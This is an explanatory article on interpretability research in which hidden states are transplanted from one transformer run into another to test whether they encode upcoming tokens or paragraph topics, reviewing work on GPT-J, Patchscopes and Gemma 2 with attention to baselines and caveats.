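# Transplanting single hidden states into new contexts to test what future text they carry

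## How a hidden state is moved from one run to another

Large language models write text one small piece, or token, at a time, and for each token they compute a stack of numerical vectors called hidden states. Interpretability researchers can test fairly directly whether these vectors carry information about text the model has yet to write. They copy the vectors for one token from one run of the model into a run on an unrelated prompt, then let the model continue. A continuation that resembles what was coming in the first run is evidence that the copied vectors held information about it. Since 2023, researchers have used this method to look for the next few words of a sentence, the topic of the next paragraph and the rhyme at the end of a line of verse. Some have also trained models to describe a copied vector in words.

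### What a transformer computes

All the models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The split varies between models, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A transformer then turns each token into a vector and passes it through a series of layers, each of which updates it. GPT-J-6B, used in the earliest experiment, has 28 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A hidden state is the vector for one token after one layer, so a ten-token prompt produces 280 hidden states in GPT-J.

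Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector already there. Leaving out a normalisation step, *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) writes the update for the token at position $i$ and layer $l$ as

$$a_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}\big(h_{\le i}^{l-1}\big), \qquad h_i^{l} = a_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\big(a_i^{l}\big)$$

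The residual stream is the running sum at one position, and a hidden state is the value of that sum at one layer. The subscript $\le i$ means that attention draws only on the token's own position and earlier ones. The superscript $l-1$ means that attention uses the states from the layer below.

After the last layer, the unembedding step converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the most probable token. It then appends that token to the input and runs again, so every new token gets its own column of hidden states. That column is connected to the earlier text only through attention. In practice, the software stores the vectors that attention needs from each earlier position, called keys and values, and later tokens use the stored copies. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) swaps these keys and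 values between two versions of a model. Whatever a later token receives from an earlier position therefore comes through the hidden states at that position, so changing those states changes what the rest of the text can draw on.

### The transplant, step by step

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, explain their procedure with a sentence about a sports arena.

1. The model runs on "Madison Square Garden is located in". This is the source run, and its continuation is "New York City". The researcher saves the hidden state of the last token, "in", at some layer $l$.
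2. A second run starts on the receiving prompt, "Tell me something about". The prompt is neutral: it has nothing to do with arenas or cities, and nobody would expect "New York City" to follow it.
3. When the second run reaches layer $l$, the researcher overwrites the hidden state of its last token, "about", with the saved one.
4. The remaining layers do their work as usual, the model outputs a token, and generation proceeds from there.

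The question is whether "New", "York" and "City" come out.

In symbols, the source prompt is $x = [x_1, \ldots, x_T]$ and the receiving prompt is $c = [c_1, \ldots, c_M]$, so $T$ and $M$ are the positions of their last tokens. With $G$ for the model, the source run gives the distribution $y_T = G(x)$ over next tokens, and the altered run gives

$$\hat{y}_M = G\big(c \;\|\; h_M^l := h_T^l\big)$$

where the part after the bars is the overwriting. The closer $\hat{y}_M$ comes to $y_T$, the more of what the source run needed for its prediction was in that one vector. The inference is simple because so little changes between the runs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which makes the same kind of replacement at the last position of a prompt, notes that the model and the receiving prompt stay the same and that decoding is greedy, so any change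 in the answer must come from the new state.

To test tokens further ahead, the researcher can let the model write freely after the transplant, as in the paragraph experiments, or feed it the true tokens of the source run and check its prediction at each step. Pal and colleagues' formula for later tokens uses the second method. It appends the source run's continuation to both prompts and compares what each run predicts next, with the transplanted state still in place. The altered run therefore already has "New" in its context when it has to produce "York", and a model might well guess "York" from "New" alone.

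Researchers usually call this kind of replacement activation patching, and they mostly do it between two nearly identical prompts. For example, Lincroft and colleagues take a state from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and place it in "The Colosseum is in", which changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The second prompt already calls for a city, so the state only has to supply which landmark is meant. "Tell me something about" leaves the kind of answer open, so the state has to supply much more information.

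### What later tokens receive

Suppose a hidden state is transplanted into the token "about" at layer 14 of GPT-J's 28 layers. The states of the earlier tokens, "Tell me something", don't change, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. At "about", the states below layer 14 also stay the same, and the transplanted state replaces the original at layer 14. The model then computes layers 15 to 28 from the transplanted state, while still attending to "Tell me something".

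The model then outputs a token and processes it. Each layer's attention draws on states from the layer below, so at position $M$ the new token's first 14 layers attend only to the original states for "about". Layers 15 to 28 attend to the foreign state or states computed from it. After a one-layer transplant, later tokens therefore receive the new content only above layer $l$, and a higher transplant leaves fewer layers to use it.

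The leftover states can distort the model's output. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) put states from the name "Paris Hilton" over a placeholder "x" in a prompt that led Vicuna 13B to write short descriptions of named things. Across layers 1 to 6, the descriptions changed from a kind of pasta to the hotel chain and then to the socialite. From layer 7 on, the model described the placeholder itself, for example as a "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination and attribute it to the old states of "x" in the lower layers, which later tokens can still attend to. They observed it in examples and did not measure how common it is.

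Another experiment shows the same dependence on layer when the replaced word is inside the prompt. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) used prompts such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the states for "Italy" at one layer with those for "France". In each model, replacements below a clear transition point produced "Paris", while replacements above it had no effect, and the answer was still "Rome". Presumably, the tokens after "Italy" had already received the country's name from the lower layers by that point.

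The receiving prompt can affect the result in a second way, because in the layers above the transplant, position $M$ still attends to the unchanged earlier tokens of its own prompt. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) suggests that this is why transplants at lower layers failed in its experiments: the layers above could recompute the original value from the original passage. The paper did not run the decisive test, which would have hidden the passage after the transplant. If this explanation is right, it is a good reason to use neutral receiving prompts, which contain little for the model to restore.

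Transplanting the state at every layer removes both problems at position $M$. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues (2024) used a receiving prompt of a start-of-text marker and a double newline, and replaced the double newline's state at every layer with that of a double newline from a longer text. This removes everything the model computed at that position from the receiving prompt. Later tokens can attend to the transplanted states at every layer, and the only other prompt text available to them is the start marker. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had listed patching several layers at once as a possible remedy for contamination.

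In the source run, the first word of a new paragraph could attend to the double newline and everything before it, including the user's instructions. In the receiving run, it can get information about the source text only from the one transplanted column of states. This restriction is deliberate, but it makes a poor continuation weak evidence about how well the source run was prepared for its next paragraph, since much of the preparation may have been at other positions. Transplanting the states at all layers also doesn't show which layer's state produced the effect.

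### Why the final layer fixes the first token

Copying every layer has a further cost. Write $D$ for the unembedding step and $L$ for the last layer. The source run's prediction is $y_T = D(h_T^L)$, a function of the final-layer state and nothing else. Overwrite $h_M^L$ with $h_T^L$ and the altered run's prediction is

$$\hat{y}_M = D(h_T^L) = y_T$$

When a hidden state is written into the last layer, the receiving run makes the same next-token prediction as the source run, whatever the receiving prompt was, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues also observe. In the arena example, greedy decoding would always put "New" after "Tell me something about", which would show only that the source run was about to output "New".

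Transplanting only the final layer directly changes only the next token. There is no higher layer to use the transplanted state, and later tokens attend only to the layers below it, which still hold the original states for "about". The effect is the same as typing "New" after the receiving prompt by hand. Any information the state holds about "York" or "City" has to reach later tokens from lower layers, which fits the finding in GPT-J that middle layers are the best source for tokens beyond the next one.

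An all-layer transplant copies the final layer along with the rest of the column, which in effect gives the model its next token. This matters a good deal when testing for paragraph topics, because the first word of a paragraph often names its subject. Pochinkov and colleagues point out that comparing the transplant with a bare double newline therefore makes it look better than it should. For their comparison runs, they used no transplant and added the first one or two true tokens of the paragraph to the neutral prompt. Most of the later paragraph work uses this revealed-token baseline. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) attributes a jump at the output layer to the same direct effect on the first token.

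The problem sets in gradually before layer $L$. *Gathered, Not Admitted* treats only layers 36 to 42 as interpretable in its setting. Deeper transplants replaced all of the late computation, so a changed answer no longer showed that the model had incorporated and used the transplanted information.

### The general description and its caveat

Patchscopes is the name of a framework as well as a paper. It describes any transplant by what the researcher takes and where it goes. On the source side are a prompt, a position, a model and a layer. On the receiving side there are five choices: the receiving prompt, the position $i^*$ in it, a mapping $f$ applied to the vector on the way, the receiving model, and the layer $l^*$. The operation itself is

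$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\,l^*} \leftarrow f\big(h_i^{l}\big)$$

with the bar marking the receiving run. The arena example uses the same model and the same layer on both sides, the last position of a generic prompt, and a mapping that leaves the vector as it is. Set $l^*$ to the last layer instead and the result is the logit lens, an older technique that applies the unembedding step to intermediate states. The mapping earns its place when the two models differ: Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to carry states from a smaller model into a larger one of the same family.

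The receiving prompt can also be written to elicit a specific fact. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested whether the state of "States" in "United States" gives access to the country's largest city. They replaced the state of "x" in "The largest city in x" with that of "States" and looked for the city's name in the next 20 tokens. There is no theory yet for predicting which settings will work. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), a lay guide to the method, recommends starting with the same layer in both runs and a position late in the receiving prompt, where contamination is less likely.

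Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers that run after the transplant can add information, so a correct output does not guarantee that the state stored all of it. This caveat applies to every experiment of this type. The procedure does guarantee that nothing more can arrive from the source prompt, because the state is no longer in that context. In the arena example, the transplant succeeds whether the state of "in" already encodes "New York City" or encodes only something like "the location of Madison Square Garden" and the upper layers supply the city from what the model learned in training.

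Later work suggests that the worry is justified. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six of the attribute questions from earlier papers, giving it the source text but no hidden state. It averaged 64% correct, against 38% for Patchscopes on the same model, so the questions could be answered without access to the source run's internals. Li and colleagues also found that when the reading model has information that the source model lacks, its answers often come from that information.

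The layers after the transplant help produce the output, but this is less of a problem for studying upcoming text when the source and receiving models are the same, because the same layers would have produced the words in the source run. A successful transplant therefore still shows that this one vector was enough, given the model's ordinary processing, to lead to those words, though not that it already contained them in finished form. A failed transplant is even weaker evidence because, as Pal and colleagues point out, the information may be present but less prominent. They went on to train receiving prompts to bring it out.

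The main alternative to a transplant is a probe, a small and usually linear model that researchers train on labelled examples to predict some fact from a hidden state. High accuracy shows that the fact can be decoded from the state, but Ma and Rui (2026) stress in *Where's the Plan?* that it cannot show that the information drives what the model writes. A transplant into a fixed prompt needs no labels or preset list of answers, and when it works, the model's own layers have turned the state into text.

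## Predicting the next few tokens from one state in GPT-J

Pal and colleagues applied probes and transplants to the same hidden states of GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. They knew of no earlier work on decoding text several tokens ahead from a single state. Their best method used one state from the middle of the network and matched GPT-J's own prediction for the token after next about 48% of the time. But the method was also given the true next token, so the state may account for only part of the 48%, and the main difficulty in interpreting the experiment is working out how much.

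### Positions and scoring

The text came from the Pile, the 825 GB dataset used to train GPT-J. Pal and colleagues sampled 100,000 token positions to train their readers and another 1,000 to test them. The test positions had an average of 535 tokens before them. To simplify the analysis, they kept only positions where GPT-J's top prediction for the next token was correct.

They numbered the targets from zero. In the sentence about Madison Square Garden, N=0 is the next token, "New", and N=1 is the one after it, "York". The furthest target was N=3, four tokens ahead. A language model already predicts N=0, so the interesting targets are N=1 through N=3.

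A prediction counted as correct if it matched GPT-J's own output, even if the document continued differently. Accuracy is the share of positions where the reader's top token matches the top token GPT-J predicts from the whole original context. A second measure, surprisal, is minus the log of the probability that GPT-J gives to the reader's top token. Lower is better, so a wrong token that GPT-J rates as likely scores better than one it rates as unlikely.

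### Four readers

The simplest readers are linear maps, which multiply the state by a matrix of learned weights. Pal and colleagues trained two kinds. The direct map $g_\theta$ goes from the state to a score for each of GPT-J's 50,400 vocabulary entries. The hidden-state map $f_\theta$ estimates the final-layer state at a later position and leaves the decoding to GPT-J's own unembedding step $D$:

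$$\hat{z}_{T+N} = g_\theta\big(h_T^l\big), \qquad \hat{h}_{T+N}^{L} = f_\theta\big(h_T^l\big), \qquad \hat{y}_{T+N} = D\big(\hat{h}_{T+N}^{L}\big)$$

$\hat{z}$ stands for the scores before GPT-J's usual conversion to probabilities. In the arena example, $f_\theta$ takes the state of "in" and has to produce the final-layer state that GPT-J will later compute at "New", which decodes to "York". Every map takes a single state as its only input, so $f_\theta$ does not receive "New". Each combination of layer and distance has its own map, which gives 112 maps of each kind.

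The other two methods transplant the hidden state into a new prompt. The first requires no training. Pal and colleagues wrote four ordinary prompts and replaced the last token's hidden state in each with the one being tested. One prompt was "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", followed by an opening quotation mark. The others, such as "The concepts in this hidden state listed are:", were meant to get the model to produce a list or a description.

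The last reader replaces the wording with a soft prompt: ten vectors that take the place of token embeddings and need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts these vectors while GPT-J's own weights stay fixed, and each layer gets its own set. With $M = 10$, the objective for layer $l$ is

$$c_{\mathrm{opt}}^{(l)} = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{y}_{M+N}\,;\,y_{T+N}\big)$$

$$\hat{y}_{M+N} = G\big([c_1,\ldots,c_M,\,x_{T+1},\ldots,x_{T+N}] \;\|\; h_M^l := h_T^l\big)$$

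The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. Training therefore pushes the transplant run's probabilities for the whole vocabulary towards the source run's, which is a stricter target than matching only the top token. Training used 10,000 of the 100,000 training positions.

For their main results, Pal and colleagues trained the prompt vectors only for N=1 and tested them at every distance. These vectors also did well at the other distances, whereas vectors trained for another distance did poorly at N=1.

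### Accuracy by distance, layer and token type

At N=1, the trained prompt reached just over 48%, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it using counts of adjacent pairs in 900,000 Pile documents. At N=3, the trained prompt still reached 46.9% and the ordinary prompts 36.5%, while the linear maps reached only 15.8% and 14.7%. Surprisal at N=3 was 3.9 for the trained prompt and 5.7 for the ordinary ones.

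At N=1, the trained prompt was most accurate with states from layer 14, halfway up the network, whereas at N=0 accuracy peaked at the last layer. Pal and colleagues took this as a sign that the middle layers encode information about subsequent tokens.

The peak shows the layer at which a transplanted state is most useful to the rest of the model, which may not be the layer at which the state contains the most information about the coming text. A state from a higher layer has been through more computation, so it may contain more of that information, but later tokens have fewer layers left in which to use it. Transplant accuracy would therefore have to fall at some point even if information about "York" kept growing all the way to layer 28.

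The breakdown by token type covers layer 14 and N=1. The categories describe the last token of the source text, and they overlap.

| Last token of the source text | Share of test set | Direct map | Hidden-state map | Ordinary prompts | Trained prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, no leading space | 12% | 21.7 | 25.2 | 9.2 | 32.5 |
| Lowercase, leading space | 42% | 26.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 51.9 |
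| Uppercase, no leading space | 2.4% | 29.2 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| Uppercase, leading space | 1.9% | 26.3 | 26.3 | 10.5 | 31.6 |
| Shorter than 4 characters | 57.8% | 26.5 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 46.9 |
| 4 characters or longer | 42.2% | 23.9 | 24.4 | 18.0 | 52.1 |
| Punctuation | 15.7% | 28.7 | 28.7 | 16.6 | 47.8 |
| Numerical | 2.4% | 12.5 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 33.3 |

The trained prompt beat the linear maps by the most after longer tokens and after lowercase tokens with a leading space, which usually begin a word. Pal and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's upper layers can access information about how to complete long words that a linear map can't easily extract. They also write that the trained prompt beat the linear model for every type of token, but their figures show one exception, uppercase tokens without a space. The test set has about 24 such positions, so the difference is one or two tokens.

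The rows for short and long tokens together cover the whole test set, so averaging them, weighted by their shares, gives each method's overall accuracy at layer 14. This is about 49% for the trained prompt, 25% for each linear map and 20% for the ordinary prompts. At this layer, transplanting a state into an ordinary prompt did no better than the bigram baseline, a table of adjacent token pairs. In their discussion, Pal and colleagues credit only the linear maps and the trained prompt with beating that baseline.

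Pal and colleagues scored multi-token named entities separately to check whether the method works mainly on names, where GPT-J has memorised a fixed sequence of tokens. The accuracies were 44%, 42% and 37% for N=1, 2 and 3, similar to the overall figures or slightly lower. They concluded that information about later tokens is broadly present. This rules out names as the source of the overall result, but common phrases and words split into several tokens could still contribute a lot.

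### One row of the "Marty McFly" display

Pal and colleagues also used the trained prompts to build a tool called the Future Lens. It transplants each token's state at each layer, one at a time, and prints the most likely sequence of four upcoming tokens for each state. Their example is the text "Marty McFly from", which GPT-J splits into "Mart", "y", "Mc", "Fly" and "from".

In the row for layer 25, one state in five yields a whole phrase. The best-known result is the state of "from", which decodes to "Back to the Future" with high confidence. The state of "Mart" gives a line break and what looks like a scrap of web code. The state of "y" gives "Mc and I'm", in which only the first token is right. The state of "Mc" correctly gives "Fly", followed by a new paragraph starting with "The". The state of "Fly" gives a possessive ending, a line break and "The first".

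In the lower layers of "from", the first decoded token is often a place, such as "Australia" or "Boston", as it might be after "from" in any sentence about a person. Pal and colleagues see the first association with a film at around layer 6. "Back to the" appears at layer 17, and the full title only at layer 25.

A method trained to decode future text from a hidden state evidently also decodes some earlier text. Between layers 10 and 24, for example, the state of "Fly" decodes to phrases such as "movie Marty McFly", which repeat the name in the source text.

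Pal, Sun and colleagues write on the project page for *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023) that when GPT-J reads "from", "it already knows that it wants to say Back to the Future". In the paper, they write more cautiously that the state suggests the model has connected Marty McFly with the film. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, since the layers above the transplant could turn a link to the film into its title. It is also unclear how much the model needs the transplanted state to predict "to the Future" once "Back" is in place.

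The bottom row, for layer 28, gives a hint about that, because a transplant into the last layer determines only the first word. The output is "Back" followed by "future" and a full stop, so "Back" alone was evidently not enough to produce the title with that layer's prompt. At layer 25, three more layers could use the state, and the output was the full title. This is one example, and each layer has its own trained prompt, so it can only illustrate the kind of comparison that would be informative.

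### The true tokens in the context

With both the ordinary and the trained prompts, the receiving run contains the true tokens up to the target, so "New" is already there when GPT-J has to predict "York". At N=3, the run contains three true tokens. The state therefore only has to help GPT-J predict one more token after correct text, rather than lead it to a four-token phrase unaided.

The bigram baseline partly addresses this problem. It measures how often pair counts alone would predict the top token from "New", and its 20.1% is well below the trained prompt's result. But GPT-J can also combine "New" with the wording of the receiving prompt, and a trained prompt can help it guess better. At N=2 and N=3, several true tokens are available, so pair counts are too weak a comparison. Pal and colleagues give a bigram figure only for N=1.

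The results at different distances suggest that the true tokens matter a good deal. The linear maps never receive them, and their accuracy falls from about 25% at N=1 to about 15% at N=3. The trained prompt's accuracy is nearly the same at both distances (48% and 46.9%). Accuracy with the ordinary prompts rises from about 20% to 36.5%, though this comparison is rough because the first figure is for layer 14 and the second is for the best layer. A single state should carry less information about the fourth token ahead than about the second, so if accuracy rises with distance, the most likely reason is that the run contains more of the true text.

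The linear maps aren't given the true tokens, yet at N=1 they reach 25%, about five points above the bigram model, which is given the next token. But the maps may be getting the next token from the state. GPT-J predicted that token correctly at every test position, so at least in the later layers the state strongly encodes "New". A linear map could detect "New" and use a learned association to predict "York", even if the state contained nothing about "York" in particular.

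A revealed-token baseline, with the same prompt and true tokens but no transplant, would largely separate the state's contribution from that of the prompt and tokens. If "Tell me something about New" already led to "York", a correct prediction with the transplant would not show that the state carried that word. If accuracy were 20% without the transplant and 48% with it, the state would account for the 28-point difference.

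### What the trained prompt adds

The trained prompt needs to be compared with a soft prompt of the same length, trained on the same examples with the same true tokens, but without a transplanted state. This is because ten optimised vectors may be a much better context than ordinary wording for continuing a random piece of the Pile, whatever state goes into the last position.

The prompt probably can't be supplying the specific answers, because the same ten vectors serve every source text and so can't hold "York" for one position and "Future" for another. Ten vectors of 4,096 numbers also come to only about 41,000 trained values per layer, compared with roughly 17 million for a hidden-state map and 206 million for a direct map. The trained prompt still did about twice as well as either map at N=1, with a tenth of the training data. Whatever it adds must be general, such as a tendency to continue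 text in the style of the Pile or to complete words and stock phrases.

However, general help can improve predictions a lot when "New" is in the context. The experiment contains a control for this, although Pal and colleagues don't describe it as one. They trained a soft prompt for every layer up to layer 28, and a transplant at layer 28 can't influence any token after the next one. At N=1, the layer-28 prompt therefore has the true token but no usable state. Any advantage of layer 14 over layer 28 must come from the transplanted state, since the two readers are otherwise the same. The trained prompt's accuracy peaks in the middle layers, so the state does contribute. The gap between layers 14 and 28 is the right measure of how much. That gap is smaller than the headline 48% and could differ from the 28-point margin over the bigram model.

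Even this gap would not show that the state held "York" in finished form, since GPT-J's upper layers help compute the prediction and training selects a context in which they do this well. The result suggests that the state contains enough information to narrow down the later tokens considerably, given a suitable context and the correct text so far.

The same question comes up in work on faster text generation. In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) added meaningless placeholder tokens to a prompt and looked at the model's predictions at those positions. For the question "what is two plus two?", the correct future tokens were among the 200 highest-scoring ones. After fine-tuning with special mask tokens, they were in the top 10. The word "uncovering" in the paper's full title implies that the model already had this potential. The first result partly supports this,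 since a rank within the top 200 is far better than chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The rise to the top 10 came after training had added new weights, so it could reflect either better access to information the model already had or newly learned predictions.

Goel, Gagrani and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing*, avoided the ambiguity by not training anything. They appended one or two artificial inputs to the text, each starting as the average of the prompt's token embeddings, and read predictions for later tokens from Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They then used the same model to check the predictions and kept those that matched its normal output. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this produced up to 26% more tokens per second than ordinary decoding.

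Goel and colleagues also compared the hidden state at an artificial input with the state that the true next token would have had. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the two states grew more similar after layer 15 when the guess was right, reaching a cosine similarity of about 0.45. For rejected guesses, the similarity levelled off near 0.35. A model can evidently make some progress on predicting a later token before it has the one in between, without being trained to do so. But the artificial inputs attend to all the preceding text, so this is evidence about the states of the whole text and can't show how much any one token's state contains.

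### Predictable positions

The choice of test positions also affects the 48%. Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text such as the middles of words, fixed phrases, and passages where the context leaves few options. The accuracy would probably be lower at an arbitrary position in the Pile.

They did measure how accuracy varies with GPT-J's confidence in its next-token prediction. For the trained prompt at N=1, the results were:

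| GPT-J's confidence | Accuracy at N=1 |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

Pal and colleagues conclude that users of the tool can generally trust the decoded tokens when the model is confident. It is harder to tell from the table what the state contains, because text that GPT-J predicts easily with the full context will often be easy to predict with very little context too. If the source text is halfway through a familiar name, the true next token may be enough to predict the one after it. A baseline without the state could therefore match the 95% success rate. The low-confidence positions might be more informative, but the 26% there also lacks a matching baseline, since the bigram model's 20.1% is an average over all positions.

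One benefit of the selection is that GPT-J's own choice at N=0 matches the true token, so the first appended token never contradicts the state. Without the selection, a state might encode "Los Angeles" while the text continued with "New", and a failure to predict "York" would be weak evidence about what the state held.

Pal and colleagues list as limitations that they tested only one model, used mostly English text, and stopped at the fourth token. Later researchers have studied other models, mostly using the linear maps, which take less compute to train than soft prompts and don't require the true tokens.

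### Linear readers on newer models

The choice between "a" and "an" is a good test of whether a model uses information about a later token, because the right article depends on the word after it. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) trained hidden-state maps on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1b. Each map takes the state from which the model predicts the article and estimates the final-layer state one position later, from which the model predicts the following word. Kim and Lee filtered more strictly than Pal and colleagues, keeping only cases from Wikipedia where the model's top choice was right for both the article and the next word.

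In late layers, the true word was among the map's top five guesses about 90% of the time. Maps trained at random tokens with the same filter did much worse. Top-five agreement is more lenient than the measure used for GPT-J, so the 90% and the 48% are not comparable. The random-token comparison is more useful because it shows that selecting predictable text does not fully explain the high figure. The late peak also makes sense, because the model needs some information about the noun to choose the article before it.

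Kim and Lee then tested whether the model uses this information. They first found a direction in the space of token embeddings that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound. They fitted it on words where spelling and sound agree, and it still classified nearly all the exceptions correctly, including 41 out of 41 in Llama, where the test words were ones like "hour" and "university". Next they carried the direction back to the earlier position. This is simple because they had constrained the map's matrix $W_\ell$ to be orthogonal, so that its transpose is its inverse. With $\mathbf{d}$ for the sound direction, the corresponding direction in the earlier state is

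$$\mathbf{s}_\ell = \frac{W_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{d}}{\lVert W_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

Finally, they changed the state's component along $\mathbf{s}_\ell$ to the average value for the other article and let the model continue. At the best layers, the top choice flipped from "a" to "an" or the reverse in 84–90% of cases.

This goes beyond *Future Lens*, which shows what a reader can recover but not what the model relies on. However, the steering result has another possible explanation. In normal English, the article always matches the sound of the next word, so a map trained on English text could learn to predict vowel-initial words from a state that favours "an". The sound direction, when carried back through the map, would then partly be the direction for "an" itself, and moving along it would flip the article. That could weaken the steering result, although the article alone can't explain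 why the map so often ranks the noun in its top five. Kim and Lee note that they have not identified the exact computation.

Training has a large effect on how well later tokens can be predicted from a state. In *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*, Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.2 1B with a LayerSkip version of it, which has had extra training to predict the next token from its early layers. They fitted a separate linear reader for each layer and each of the next three tokens, keeping the model's own output step fixed. The target tokens came from reference solutions to mathematics, coding and reasoning problems.

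At the intermediate layers, the LayerSkip model predicted the next token better by up to 22 points. It also did better two and three tokens ahead, though its lead shrank with distance, except on a coding benchmark, where the two models were within a point of each other at three tokens ahead. The extra training had rewarded only next-token prediction, so the improvement further ahead was a side effect.

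Suleymanzade and colleagues argue that because the output step is fixed, a reader can extract only information already in the state. That is a little too strong, because the linear map is itself trained and can learn which tokens tend to follow which. If the LayerSkip states make the next token easier to read, a map can use that token to guess the one after it. The shrinking margin fits this explanation. The comparison still shows that early states in the LayerSkip model are a better basis for predicting several tokens.

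The practical purpose of this work is speculative decoding, in which a fast drafting step proposes several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained a drafter on the first four layers and achieved a speed-up over ordinary decoding of 2.5 to 3.0 times for Llama 3.2 1B and 3.5 to 4.0 times for the LayerSkip version. Their main method uses looped models, which pass each token through the same layers repeatedly, and achieves a speed-up of up to 7.5 times.

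Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, cite the GPT-J result as evidence that models plan for some tokens beyond the next one, but call the effect limited. They tried to strengthen it during pretraining by adding a small component to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The component uses the last hidden state at one position to predict the model's own hidden states up to several positions later, without access to the true tokens in between. They contrast this with an earlier method that predicts each state from the current state and the next token, which they think teaches a model about transitions rather than anticipation. The linear maps and the transplants in GPT-J differ in the same way.

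They then trained linear probes on the final-layer states of several models. Training on multiple future tokens generally made tokens beyond the next one easier to decode, but it made next-token prediction worse. This decline was small for most versions of LightMTP and much larger for some of the methods that predict later tokens directly.

The training also improved performance on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. The best LightMTP model solved 56.7% of the held-out puzzles, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training. Its early steps also left the target within reach more often, as one would expect if the model took later steps into account. So a model of ordinary design can hold more information about later tokens than it learns to hold from next-token training alone, and the GPT-J figures describe one model trained on one objective.

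## Carrying a paragraph's topic across a double newline in Gemma 2

The GPT-J experiments tested single tokens, at most four positions ahead. In *Extracting Paragraphs*, a workshop paper from September 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues asked how much of a paragraph is already determined when a model starts writing it. They transplanted the state of the double newline before a paragraph, let the model write freely, and measured how close the new text was in meaning to the original paragraph. It was usually close, but text generated from an otherwise empty prompt containing the original paragraph's first two tokens was almost as close.

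### Two paragraphs on unrelated topics

Pochinkov and colleagues generated the source texts with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google DeepMind. They prompted it to write about one topic in a set number of words and then about a second topic at the same length, without headings or extra comments. They used 20 pairs of topics and generated 50 texts per pair, for a total of 1,000. A temperature of 0.3 kept the random choice of tokens close to the model's most likely ones. The intended layout was a paragraph on the first topic, a double newline, and a paragraph on the second. A few texts departed from this layout, for example by blending the two topics, and the team excluded these from a preliminary analysis of attention.

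Unrelated topics make a match easier to interpret. Neighbouring paragraphs in an ordinary article usually share a subject, so a transplanted state could lead to text on the right subject even if it held information only about the previous paragraph. After a switch from cooking to volcanoes, for example, only information about volcanoes can help. The team acknowledges a drawback, which is that real texts rarely change subject so abruptly. The instruction also named the second topic long before Gemma reached the newline, so the state might hold information about the request rather than anything Gemma had computed about the paragraph.

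In the preliminary analysis, tokens near the topic change attended almost exclusively to earlier tokens in their own paragraph. Over the first 18 layers, attention outputs also grew more alike within each paragraph and less alike between the two, though this contrast faded from layer 30 on. These patterns make the boundary a sensible place to look for the new topic, but even a small amount of attention to the instruction could carry a lot of information.

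The team transplanted the newline's all-layer state into a prompt containing only a start marker and a double newline. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report, the 9B model has 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. An all-layer state therefore contains about 150,000 numbers, about 37 times as many as the single vector that Pal and colleagues moved in GPT-J. A successful transplant shows that the topic is available at one token position, which is a weaker result than finding it in one vector.

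### Scoring by sentence embeddings

A new paragraph can cover the same topic in completely different words, so counting matching tokens would not work here. Pochinkov and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, and compared the vectors. With $e_a$ and $e_b$ for the embeddings of two texts, the cosine distance is

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{e_a \cdot e_b}{\lVert e_a\rVert\,\lVert e_b\rVert}$$

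The distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles, which in practice means the texts have little in common.

The documentation for the embedding model, Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, describes it as an encoder for sentences and short paragraphs. Its developers trained it to pick out each sentence's true partner from the other sentences in a batch, using cosine similarity. This kind of training rewards the model for capturing what a text is about. Two paragraphs on solar power could be close even if they made different points in a different order, so a low distance is good evidence of a shared topic but weak evidence of shared details.

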